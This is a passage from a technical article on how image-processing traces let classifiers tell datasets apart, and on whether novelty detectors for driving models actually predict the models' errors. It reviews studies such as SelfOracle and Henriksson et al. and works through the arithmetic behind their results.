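| Original Udacity frame (640 × 480) | 307,200 | 11.1 | Over 99.99% |

Pixels in real images tend to vary together. Most brighten when the sun comes out, for example, so each extra pixel adds less information than an independent one would. If every pair of pixels had a correlation of only 0.01, the separation could never exceed 0.2 standard deviations, however large the image.

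Correlation has the opposite effect on differences in fine texture. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 0.02 standard deviations brighter in one dataset, the pair separates the datasets by 0.021 standard deviations, barely more than one pixel would alone. If one is 0.02 brighter and the other 0.02 darker, the separation is 0.089, because neighbouring pixels seldom differ much. Sharpening, compression and resizing all change fine texture, so they can leave traces that are invisible to people but easy for a network to detect.

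### Traces of the original image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that image size explains much of Liu and He's result. Typical image size differs between the three web collections. Resizing all images to the same dimensions before training, here 224 × 224 pixels, leaves traces of their original size. For example, an enlarged thumbnail is smoother than a shrunken photograph.

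To test this, three networks were trained to tell the collections apart, and they reached accuracies of 84 to 87%. They were then given computer-generated textures that showed no objects. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 measuring 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, each assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Chance would give 333 in each case. Since the textures showed no objects, the networks must have responded to traces of image size.

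In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224 × 224, which partly hides the traces of the original size. Accuracy fell to between 68 and 72%. Some of this drop may come from lost detail instead, since a 112 × 112 image has only a quarter as many pixels as a 224 × 224 one.

They also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a copy resized to 224 × 224 and back. Accuracy rose to between 88 and 89%. This difference nearly reveals the original size, because the resizing removes very little from a thumbnail but much of the detail from a large photograph. The result shows that traces of size can be enough to tell the collections apart, but not that networks rely on them this much when given the whole image.

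Resizing could leave similar traces in driving data. Suppose researchers shrink whole frames to the Yale network's 160 × 60 pixels by averaging blocks of pixels. Each new pixel is then the average of 32 pixels from a Udacity frame, six times as many as from a Comma.ai frame. Averaging n pixels reduces random camera noise by a factor of √n. If both cameras are equally noisy, the shrunken Comma.ai images have √6, or about 2.4, times as much noise as the Udacity ones.

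### How much comes from content?

To measure how much of the signature comes from content, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images without using dataset labels. They converted each image to features with DINOv2, a network trained to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. They divided the images into three groups by similarity, then matched the groups to the three collections in the way that got the most images right. This placed 46.95% of images in the correct collection, against 33.3% by chance. They call this near chance, although people scored slightly lower.

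Another test of the method used DataComp images and copies upscaled by a separate network. The content was identical, so only technical traces could separate the two sets. A network trained with labels distinguished originals from copies 95% of the time, while grouping by similarity scored 50%, the same as chance.

Grouping can miss differences between datasets because it finds only the largest divisions among images. When Jaipuria and colleagues grouped 5,000 BDD100K images, the first division was between day and night. If two datasets both contained day and night driving but on different kinds of road, grouping might split the images by light and miss the difference in roads. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten groups, which matched the web collections no better, but ten is few for millions of varied images.

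In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reduced images from the same three collections to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on what remained.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Copies rebuilt by a variational autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
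| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Maps of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence captions | 63.8% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

Traces of resizing cannot directly explain an accuracy of 63.8% from captions, which contain no pixels. The collections seem to differ in content by more than the 46.95% from grouping suggests. According to Saleknia and Sabokrou, YFCC has more outdoor scenes, CC has more people and interiors, and DataComp has more product pictures.

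The layout of the scene, however, mattered little. Accuracy hardly fell when Zeng and colleagues cut the images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled them. They also infer from copies rebuilt by an autoencoder that technical traces matter less than content. That inference is weaker, because the autoencoder would probably rebuild an enlarged thumbnail as a smooth image and so preserve a trace of its original size.

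### Camera and compression traces in pretrained features

Many vision systems use features from an encoder, a large network already trained on millions of images. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features of 47 encoders retain traces of how an image was taken or processed. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the features.

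Researchers saved images at six JPEG compression settings, whose effects can be too subtle to see. With some encoders trained on images and captions, a classifier identified the setting in over 80% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. It also exceeded 80% when distinguishing three levels of sharpening or three amounts of resizing.

To test for camera traces, Ramos and colleagues collected Flickr photos with a record of the camera that took each one. They used different photographers for training and testing and masked the central 95% of each image, so that the classifier could not infer the camera from the subject. Guessing among the nine camera makers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some.

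These traces can outweigh the subject of a picture. The researchers photographed each of 730 objects and scenes once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, then used each photo to search for its partner by similarity of features. One encoder found nearly every partner when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but fewer than 85% when they came from the same type as the search photo.

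Encoders trained without captions or labels generally kept the weakest traces of processing. Their training typically includes heavily altered copies of each image, which teaches the network to ignore such changes. When Ramos and colleagues added random colour changes and blur to the training of a caption-based encoder, traces of processing became much weaker, while traces of the camera weakened less consistently.

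### From web images to driving video

Most of this evidence comes from web images, and Saleknia and Sabokrou limit their conclusions to them. Web collections mix pictures from many cameras, so a collection's technical signature is only a tendency among its images. Comma.ai's 2016 videos all come from one camera in one car, so the lens distortion, the camera's height above the road and the file compression are much the same in every frame. A driving dataset should therefore be easier to identify than a web collection.

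Research on object photographs supports this. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each image and trained a classifier on the pieces alone. The classifier still guessed the object in the full image more often than chance. The effect was considerably stronger in collections photographed under controlled conditions than in those gathered from the web. The experiment identified objects rather than datasets, but it shows how much a classifier can learn from a constant photographic set-up.

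In driving datasets, the camera is also tied to the place. If one camera films only highways and another films only city streets, a classifier can tell their images apart by the camera, the type of road or both, and the type of road alone may be enough. Jaipuria and colleagues grouped 2,000 images from seven car parks, all filmed by one fleet of cars with four cameras each. The indoor car parks formed one group, and the outdoor ones formed three groups that differed in light and ground surface.

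### Why a novelty detector may miss the signature

A classifier trained on two datasets can learn whatever distinguishes them, including small regularities. A novelty detector trains on only one dataset, so it can't learn which regularities distinguish that dataset from another. It detects such a difference only if the difference happens to change its novelty score.

In the adding-up example, a classifier trained on both datasets would separate the images almost perfectly, but a simple novelty detector could miss nearly all of the new ones. Suppose the detector measures how many standard deviations each pixel is from its average in the training data, and uses the mean of the squares as its novelty score. Familiar images score 1 on average. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 standard deviations raises the average score by only 0.02² = 0.0004. With 307,200 independent pixels, the score's standard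 deviation across images is √(2 / 307,200) = 0.00255, so the increase is 0.16 standard deviations of the score. If the threshold flags 1% of familiar images, the detector flags 1.5% of the new ones.

This may partly explain why two of the five Yale detectors trained on Udacity accepted every Comma.ai image. But a detector that merely missed the signature would still flag about 1% of the new images, so Comma.ai's plain highways probably also contributed.

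Other signatures do affect the novelty score. Random camera noise is hard to compress, so the extra noise in shrunken Comma.ai frames would add to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Strong file compression could lower the error, because it removes fine detail and makes an image easier to rebuild. A change of video settings could therefore make a familiar road seem novel or an unfamiliar one seem familiar. Detectors that compare features from a pretrained encoder could make the same mistakes, since those features can carry traces of the camera and the compression.

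### Controls for a fair test

To find out what a detector responds to, researchers would have to change one thing at a time:

| Test images | What differs from the training data | Meaning of a high alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| New drive, same camera and roads | Traffic, light and weather | The detector rejects ordinary new footage |
| New drive, same camera, other roads | The place as well | If higher than in the first row, the detector responds to the scene |
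| New drive, other camera, same roads | The camera as well | If higher than in the first row, the detector responds to the camera |
| Familiar frames with the other dataset's resizing and compression | Processing only | The detector responds to the processing |

The first row sets the baseline, which must come from whole drives that the detector has never seen. Using random frames from the training drives would cause leakage and make the baseline too low. This control corresponds to the random split of YFCC, in which the artificial datasets had no distinguishing signature.

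Before comparing datasets, researchers should resize all frames to the same resolution with the same method and save them with the same compression. This reduces the differences but may not remove them, because the new compression is applied on top of whatever processing the original files went through. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare the problem to Whac-A-Mole, because a classifier that loses one trace can switch to another.

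Researchers can check for remaining traces of the dataset by training a classifier on parts of the image that show almost none of the road, such as a narrow border. If the classifier still identifies the dataset, some traces remain. The border may also reveal the weather, so researchers should run the same check on separate drives from one dataset.

To separate the effect of the camera from that of the place, researchers need images from several cameras in each place, with the same cameras used in more than one place. Suppose a detector trained on images from camera A in one town flags 1% of images from new drives there as unfamiliar. If it flags 4% of images from camera A in a second town but 90% from camera B in the first town, it is mostly responding to the camera. Comma.ai's comma1M recordings might supply such combinations, but researchers would first have to find roads that several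 generations of the company's device had filmed.

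## Do a detector's alarms predict the driving model's errors?

A novelty detector's alarms are only a loose guide to the driving model's errors. In most tests, models do worse on images with higher novelty scores, but many alarms occur when the model is right, and some errors occur without an alarm. Every image falls into one of four cases:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image counts as familiar | No alarm needed | Missed error |
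| Image counts as novel | Needless alarm | Error caught |

A test that checks only which dataset each image came from does not measure whether a detector's alarms predict the driving model's errors. The Yale group designed its task-aware detector to predict steering error directly, but the three-dataset test scored it by which dataset each image came from.

### Perfect separation, poor prediction

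Suppose a model sees 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from a new dataset, and it is wrong on 10% of the familiar ones and 30% of the new ones. A detector that flags every new image and no familiar one separates the datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no alarm | 900 | 100 |
| New, alarm | 700 | 300 |

The detector catches 300 of the 400 errors, but 700 of its 1,000 alarms are needless. Its AUROC for telling wrong outputs from right ones is much lower. For a yes-or-no alarm,

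AUROC = ½ + (share of errors flagged − share of right outputs flagged) / 2

which gives 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.44) / 2 = 0.66. If the model were wrong equally often on both datasets, the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

The result also depends on how often the car meets something new. On a drive with 9,900 familiar images and 100 new ones, the same model makes 990 errors on the familiar images and 30 on the new ones. The detector still flags every new image and no familiar ones, but it now catches only about 3% of the errors.

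### Indian roads and real rain

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors on both questions. They used encoders from four families of large pretrained vision models: CLIP, which learnt to match images with captions; DINO and DINOv2, which learnt from unlabelled images; and Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in text. Each encoder turns an image into 512 to 1,536 numbers, called features. The researchers fitted a density model to the features of Cityscapes' training images to estimate how common any set of features is in that data. Images with a low density count as novel.

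One of their density models, a Gaussian mixture, describes the training features as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = Σ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Sₖ)

Here f is an image's features, and N is the bell curve for cluster k, with centre μₖ and spread Sₖ. The weights πₖ add up to 1. An image far from every cluster gets a low density.

Another, a normalising flow, can fit more complicated shapes. It is a reversible network g that stretches and bends the feature space until the training features follow a single bell curve centred on zero. The density of a new image is then

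p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J|

where I means that the curve has the same standard spread in every direction. The last factor, calculated from the derivatives of g, corrects for the stretching. If g doubles a single number, for example, it spreads the data over twice the width and halves the density, so the factor is 2.

The main score is FPR95, the share of novel images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. The table gives FPR95 for four encoders, each combined with a normalising flow.

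| Encoder | Indian roads | Real road hazards | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

Three of the four detectors flagged nearly every image from the Indian Driving Dataset as novel. But the country, the camera and the objects on the road all change together in that dataset, and pretrained features can carry traces of the camera, so the result does not show what the detectors responded to.

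The rain and snow images come from ACDC, a dataset of driving in bad weather. Keser and colleagues added ACDC's clear-weather images to the familiar data, so weather is the main difference. Grounding DINO with a flow, the best detector in most of the other tests, accepted about a third of the rainy images as familiar (0.34 or 0.35, depending on the version), but it flagged all the images with artificial raindrops on the lens. CLIP did better on real rain but worse on road hazards, so an engineer would need to know which change to expect before choosing an encoder.

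Even an FPR95 of 0 has a cost in false alarms, because the threshold also rejects 5% of familiar images.

### Do familiar-looking images give better results?

Keser and colleagues then tested whether their novelty score predicts errors. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes images to do semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They ran these networks on the Indian images, ranked the images from most to least familiar, and calculated the mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes) on only the most familiar ones.

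| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

The score rises at every step for all three networks, so familiarity and accuracy are linked, but the link is modest. Discarding three-quarters of the images raised the ResNet-50 network's score by only 5.8 points. If mean IoU were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the discarded images would have scored about 42%, compared with 49% for those kept. Many of the discarded images must therefore have been no harder for the network than many of the kept ones.

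Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, measured 80.95% on Cityscapes' validation images for another network of the same ResNet-101 design. The network tested on the Indian data scored about 35 points lower, and keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised its score by less than five points. Even Indian images that look relatively familiar are hard for a network trained on German ones, although differences in labelling may account for some of the gap.

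The error test also differs from an alarm in a car because it filters the Indian images by the order of their detector scores. A threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images would reject practically every Indian image, leaving almost no images to score. The order of the scores could partly reflect how simple a scene is, since an empty road may be both closer to the average training image and easier to segment.

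### Weather, night and pedestrians in BDD100K

Two earlier studies looked for the same link within BDD100K, the varied American dataset. In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues trained a network to tell every training image from every other, which tends to place similar images close together in its feature space. Their novelty score is an image's distance from the centre of the training data in that space, scaled by how much the features normally vary.

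After training on clear daytime images from BDD100K, the detector rated images from KITTI, the German dataset, as more familiar than BDD100K's own images of cloud, rain, fog and snow. It rated night images as the least familiar. KITTI was recorded with a different camera on another continent, but mostly in clear daylight. Weather and light therefore affected this detector's ratings more than the change of dataset did. A test that counted every KITTI image as novel would have penalised the detector for rating them as familiar, whether or not a driving model coped well with KITTI.

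*Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, 2022) refined the method and compared it with an autoencoder. Both learnt from 12,454 clear daytime images. The table gives the AUROC for recognising other conditions.

| Novel images | Autoencoder | Refined detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rain by day | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| Dusk or dawn | 0.640 | 0.690 |
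| Night | 0.780 | 0.804 |

These scores are far below the near-perfect scores for separating Indian from German roads, partly because the categories overlap. Some images labelled as rainy look like clear days, and a few labels are wrong. In another test, the researchers trained the detector on images without pedestrians and treated images with pedestrians as novel. The AUROC was 0.726, and it rose to 0.792 when the detector also received earlier frames and the driver's actions. Pedestrians are more common on busy streets, so the detector may have been responding to busy streets rather than to the pedestrians themselves.

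Both studies also plotted the novelty score against the errors of SegNet, a segmentation network trained on 729 clear daytime images. The earlier study tested 100 daytime and 115 night images. Night images tended to have higher novelty scores and larger errors, but the points were widely scattered. Ranjbar and colleagues suggest that some night scenes were better lit than others. Neither study gives a correlation, and the trend could come mostly from the difference between day and night. A detector that recognised only darkness would produce a similar plot but couldn't predict which night images SegNet would get wrong.

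Features can also shift a lot without changing a decision. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) degraded driving images in several ways and compared the shift in their CLIP features with the change in a hazard score. The correlation ranged from weak to moderately strong. Motion blur reversed the most hazard decisions, but the feature shifts it caused correlated only moderately with the changes in the score.

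### A monitor that weakens on new data

Henriksson and colleagues measured errors more directly, pixel by pixel. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on three other driving datasets. For each pixel, a network scores 19 classes. The researchers recorded the typical scores of correctly classified training pixels in each class. They then measured how far a new pixel's scores were from the typical scores for its predicted class, and discarded pixels beyond a chosen distance.

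The example safety requirement was for each network to keep at least 50% of the pixels while holding risk to at most 15%, where risk is 1 minus the IoU of the kept pixels. The table gives the ResNet-101 results. The AUROC measures how well the distance separates wrongly classified pixels from correct ones.

| Test data | IoU, all pixels | AUROC for errors | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
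| Cityscapes (validation) | 81.0% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 (validation) | 74.7% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 68.8% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 57.5% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

The network makes more errors on the less familiar datasets, and the monitor also gets worse at finding those errors. On BDD100K's American images, the network would have to discard over 99% of the pixels to meet the limit on risk. For PSPNet, another of the three networks, discarding more pixels sometimes raised the risk, because the monitor removed pixels that were labelled correctly and kept ones that were labelled wrongly.

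The results are probably optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues adjusted the range of thresholds to each image, which they acknowledge would be impossible in a moving car. But some of the apparent errors on A2D2 may come from its finer classes, such as a separate one for cobbled roads.

Henriksson and colleagues count a dataset as in-distribution for a network if the network meets the requirement on it. By this rule, KITTI-360's validation images are in-distribution for the ResNet-101 network but not for the smallest of the three networks, which could keep only 46% of the pixels. A detector that uses only the image and the training data would classify the images the same way for both networks.

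### Alarms before a crash

A single wrong pixel or steering angle may do no harm, so it matters more whether alarms come before accidents. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Udacity's driving simulator with a program called SelfOracle. Its novelty score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, averaged over recent frames.

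The researchers ran 72 simulated drives with three steering networks on three tracks. The networks had learnt to drive in normal conditions, and most of the test drives added darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for the variational autoencoder in the altered conditions:

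| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 (77%) | 121 | 1,027 | 28% |
| 1% | 294 (56%) | 232 | 619 | 32% |

SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures at the looser threshold, but more than 70% of its alarms were false. So many were false despite an AUROC of 0.924 because only 526 of the 9,175 windows came before a failure. A 12% false-alarm rate in the remaining windows therefore produced far more false alarms than there were failures to predict. The researchers counted closely repeated false alarms only once.

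At this threshold, 4.6% of windows in normal conditions set off a false alarm. The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its results table does not support that combination.

Most of the false alarms in the table probably came from novel images that the driving model handled correctly. The weather had changed, but the car stayed on the road. A test of whether the detector can tell datasets apart would count many of these alarms as successes.

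SelfOracle also predicted failures nearly as well six seconds ahead as closer to the crash. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues caution that this may be because the altered tracks always look fairly unusual. SelfOracle may therefore have detected bad weather, when crashes were more likely, rather than signs of a particular crash. The main criticism of the method, according to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is its lack of access to the steering network.

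### Should an alarm count if the model was right?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the model errors it catches. They want a monitor to reject any image outside the model's scope, which they define as the set of images the model gets right.

They argue in part that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar data begin. For example, a classifier of small photographs was right on 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% after they brightened the images by a factor of two, and 55.2% after a factor of three. Researchers must choose whether to call the slightly brightened images out-of-distribution, but the classifier's errors on them are a matter of fact.

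The same figures imply about 6 classifier errors per 100 original images and 45 per 100 copies brightened by a factor of three. Given 100 of each, a perfect novelty detector would flag all the bright copies and none of the originals. It would catch 88% of the errors but also reject 55 correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector for two network designs and 27 sets of novel images. When the novel images showed classes that the network did not know, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network. The 7% depends on the mix of images, as in the example of the two drives. Novel images made up a large part of these tests, and the detector would miss a larger share of the errors if novel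 images were rarer.

The choice of criterion also changed which monitors looked best. Of the six monitors the researchers compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising novel data. All of this evidence comes from small photographs with one correct label each. For steering, researchers would first have to decide how large an error counts as wrong.

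Work on driving has often judged detectors by whether they reject images from outside the training data, regardless of whether the model gets those images wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on road users and other objects cut out of KITTI and nuScenes images, then counted every picture from ImageNet, a large general collection, as novel. They acknowledge that ImageNet may include cars. A classifier could label such a car correctly, and the test would still reward the detector for rejecting it.

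One reply to Guérin and colleagues is that unfamiliar input deserves caution even when the model's output is right. For example, a steering model that always predicts zero is right on every frame of a straight road but wrong at the first bend. An alarm on the straight stretch would count as needless if alarms were judged only by the model's errors, but it would give the driver time to take over. A test also counts only errors on its own images, and the model may make others on a new road.

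*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related rule for aircraft. The system should discard a prediction if the network's internal features lack the things it normally relies on, regardless of how confident the network is or whether the prediction is correct.

Alarms on unfamiliar scenes are also useful for collecting training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle with two monitors. One records scenes that were missing from the training data so engineers can use them for retraining. The other checks for errors by comparing a camera model with a LiDAR model. In one test, the camera model classified a poster as a truck, but the LiDAR model found no vehicle there.

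The two positions differ on only one of the four cases, the novel image with a correct output. Neither justifies ignoring errors on familiar images, which a test of dataset recognition doesn't measure. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by reporting the numbers for all four cases, so that engineers could decide how much needless alarms matter.

### Monitors that predict errors directly

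Several newer studies also judge detectors by how well their alarms match the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the images come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls novelty detection at best "a rough proxy" for a model's errors.

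Testing such a monitor on a new driving dataset is harder because the monitor itself may transfer badly, as Henriksson and colleagues found. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) has a suitable design. Using three segmentation networks, the researchers fit a failure predictor on 300 Cityscapes images and reserve 400 ACDC images for the final test. However, they use 406 other ACDC images during development, so the final test measures performance on new images from a dataset they have already used.

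In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors to predict the errors of two driving networks. LaneSegNet maps the lanes, and VAD plans the car's path. The table gives the monitors' AUROC for predicting large errors.

| Network | Monitor reads internal features | Monitor reads other information |
|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | 0.780 | 0.825 (the network's output) |
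| VAD | 0.868 | 0.924 (planned path, driving command and the car's motion) |

Adding the internal features to the other information brought no clear improvement, which complicates the case for monitors that look inside the driving network. In the simulator tests of *ThirdEye*, saliency maps gave better warnings than camera images, but the tests compared them only with camera images, so the network's output might have done just as well. The same doubt applies to the Yale detector, because the predicted angle and the car's speed might be enough to predict many of the steering errors.
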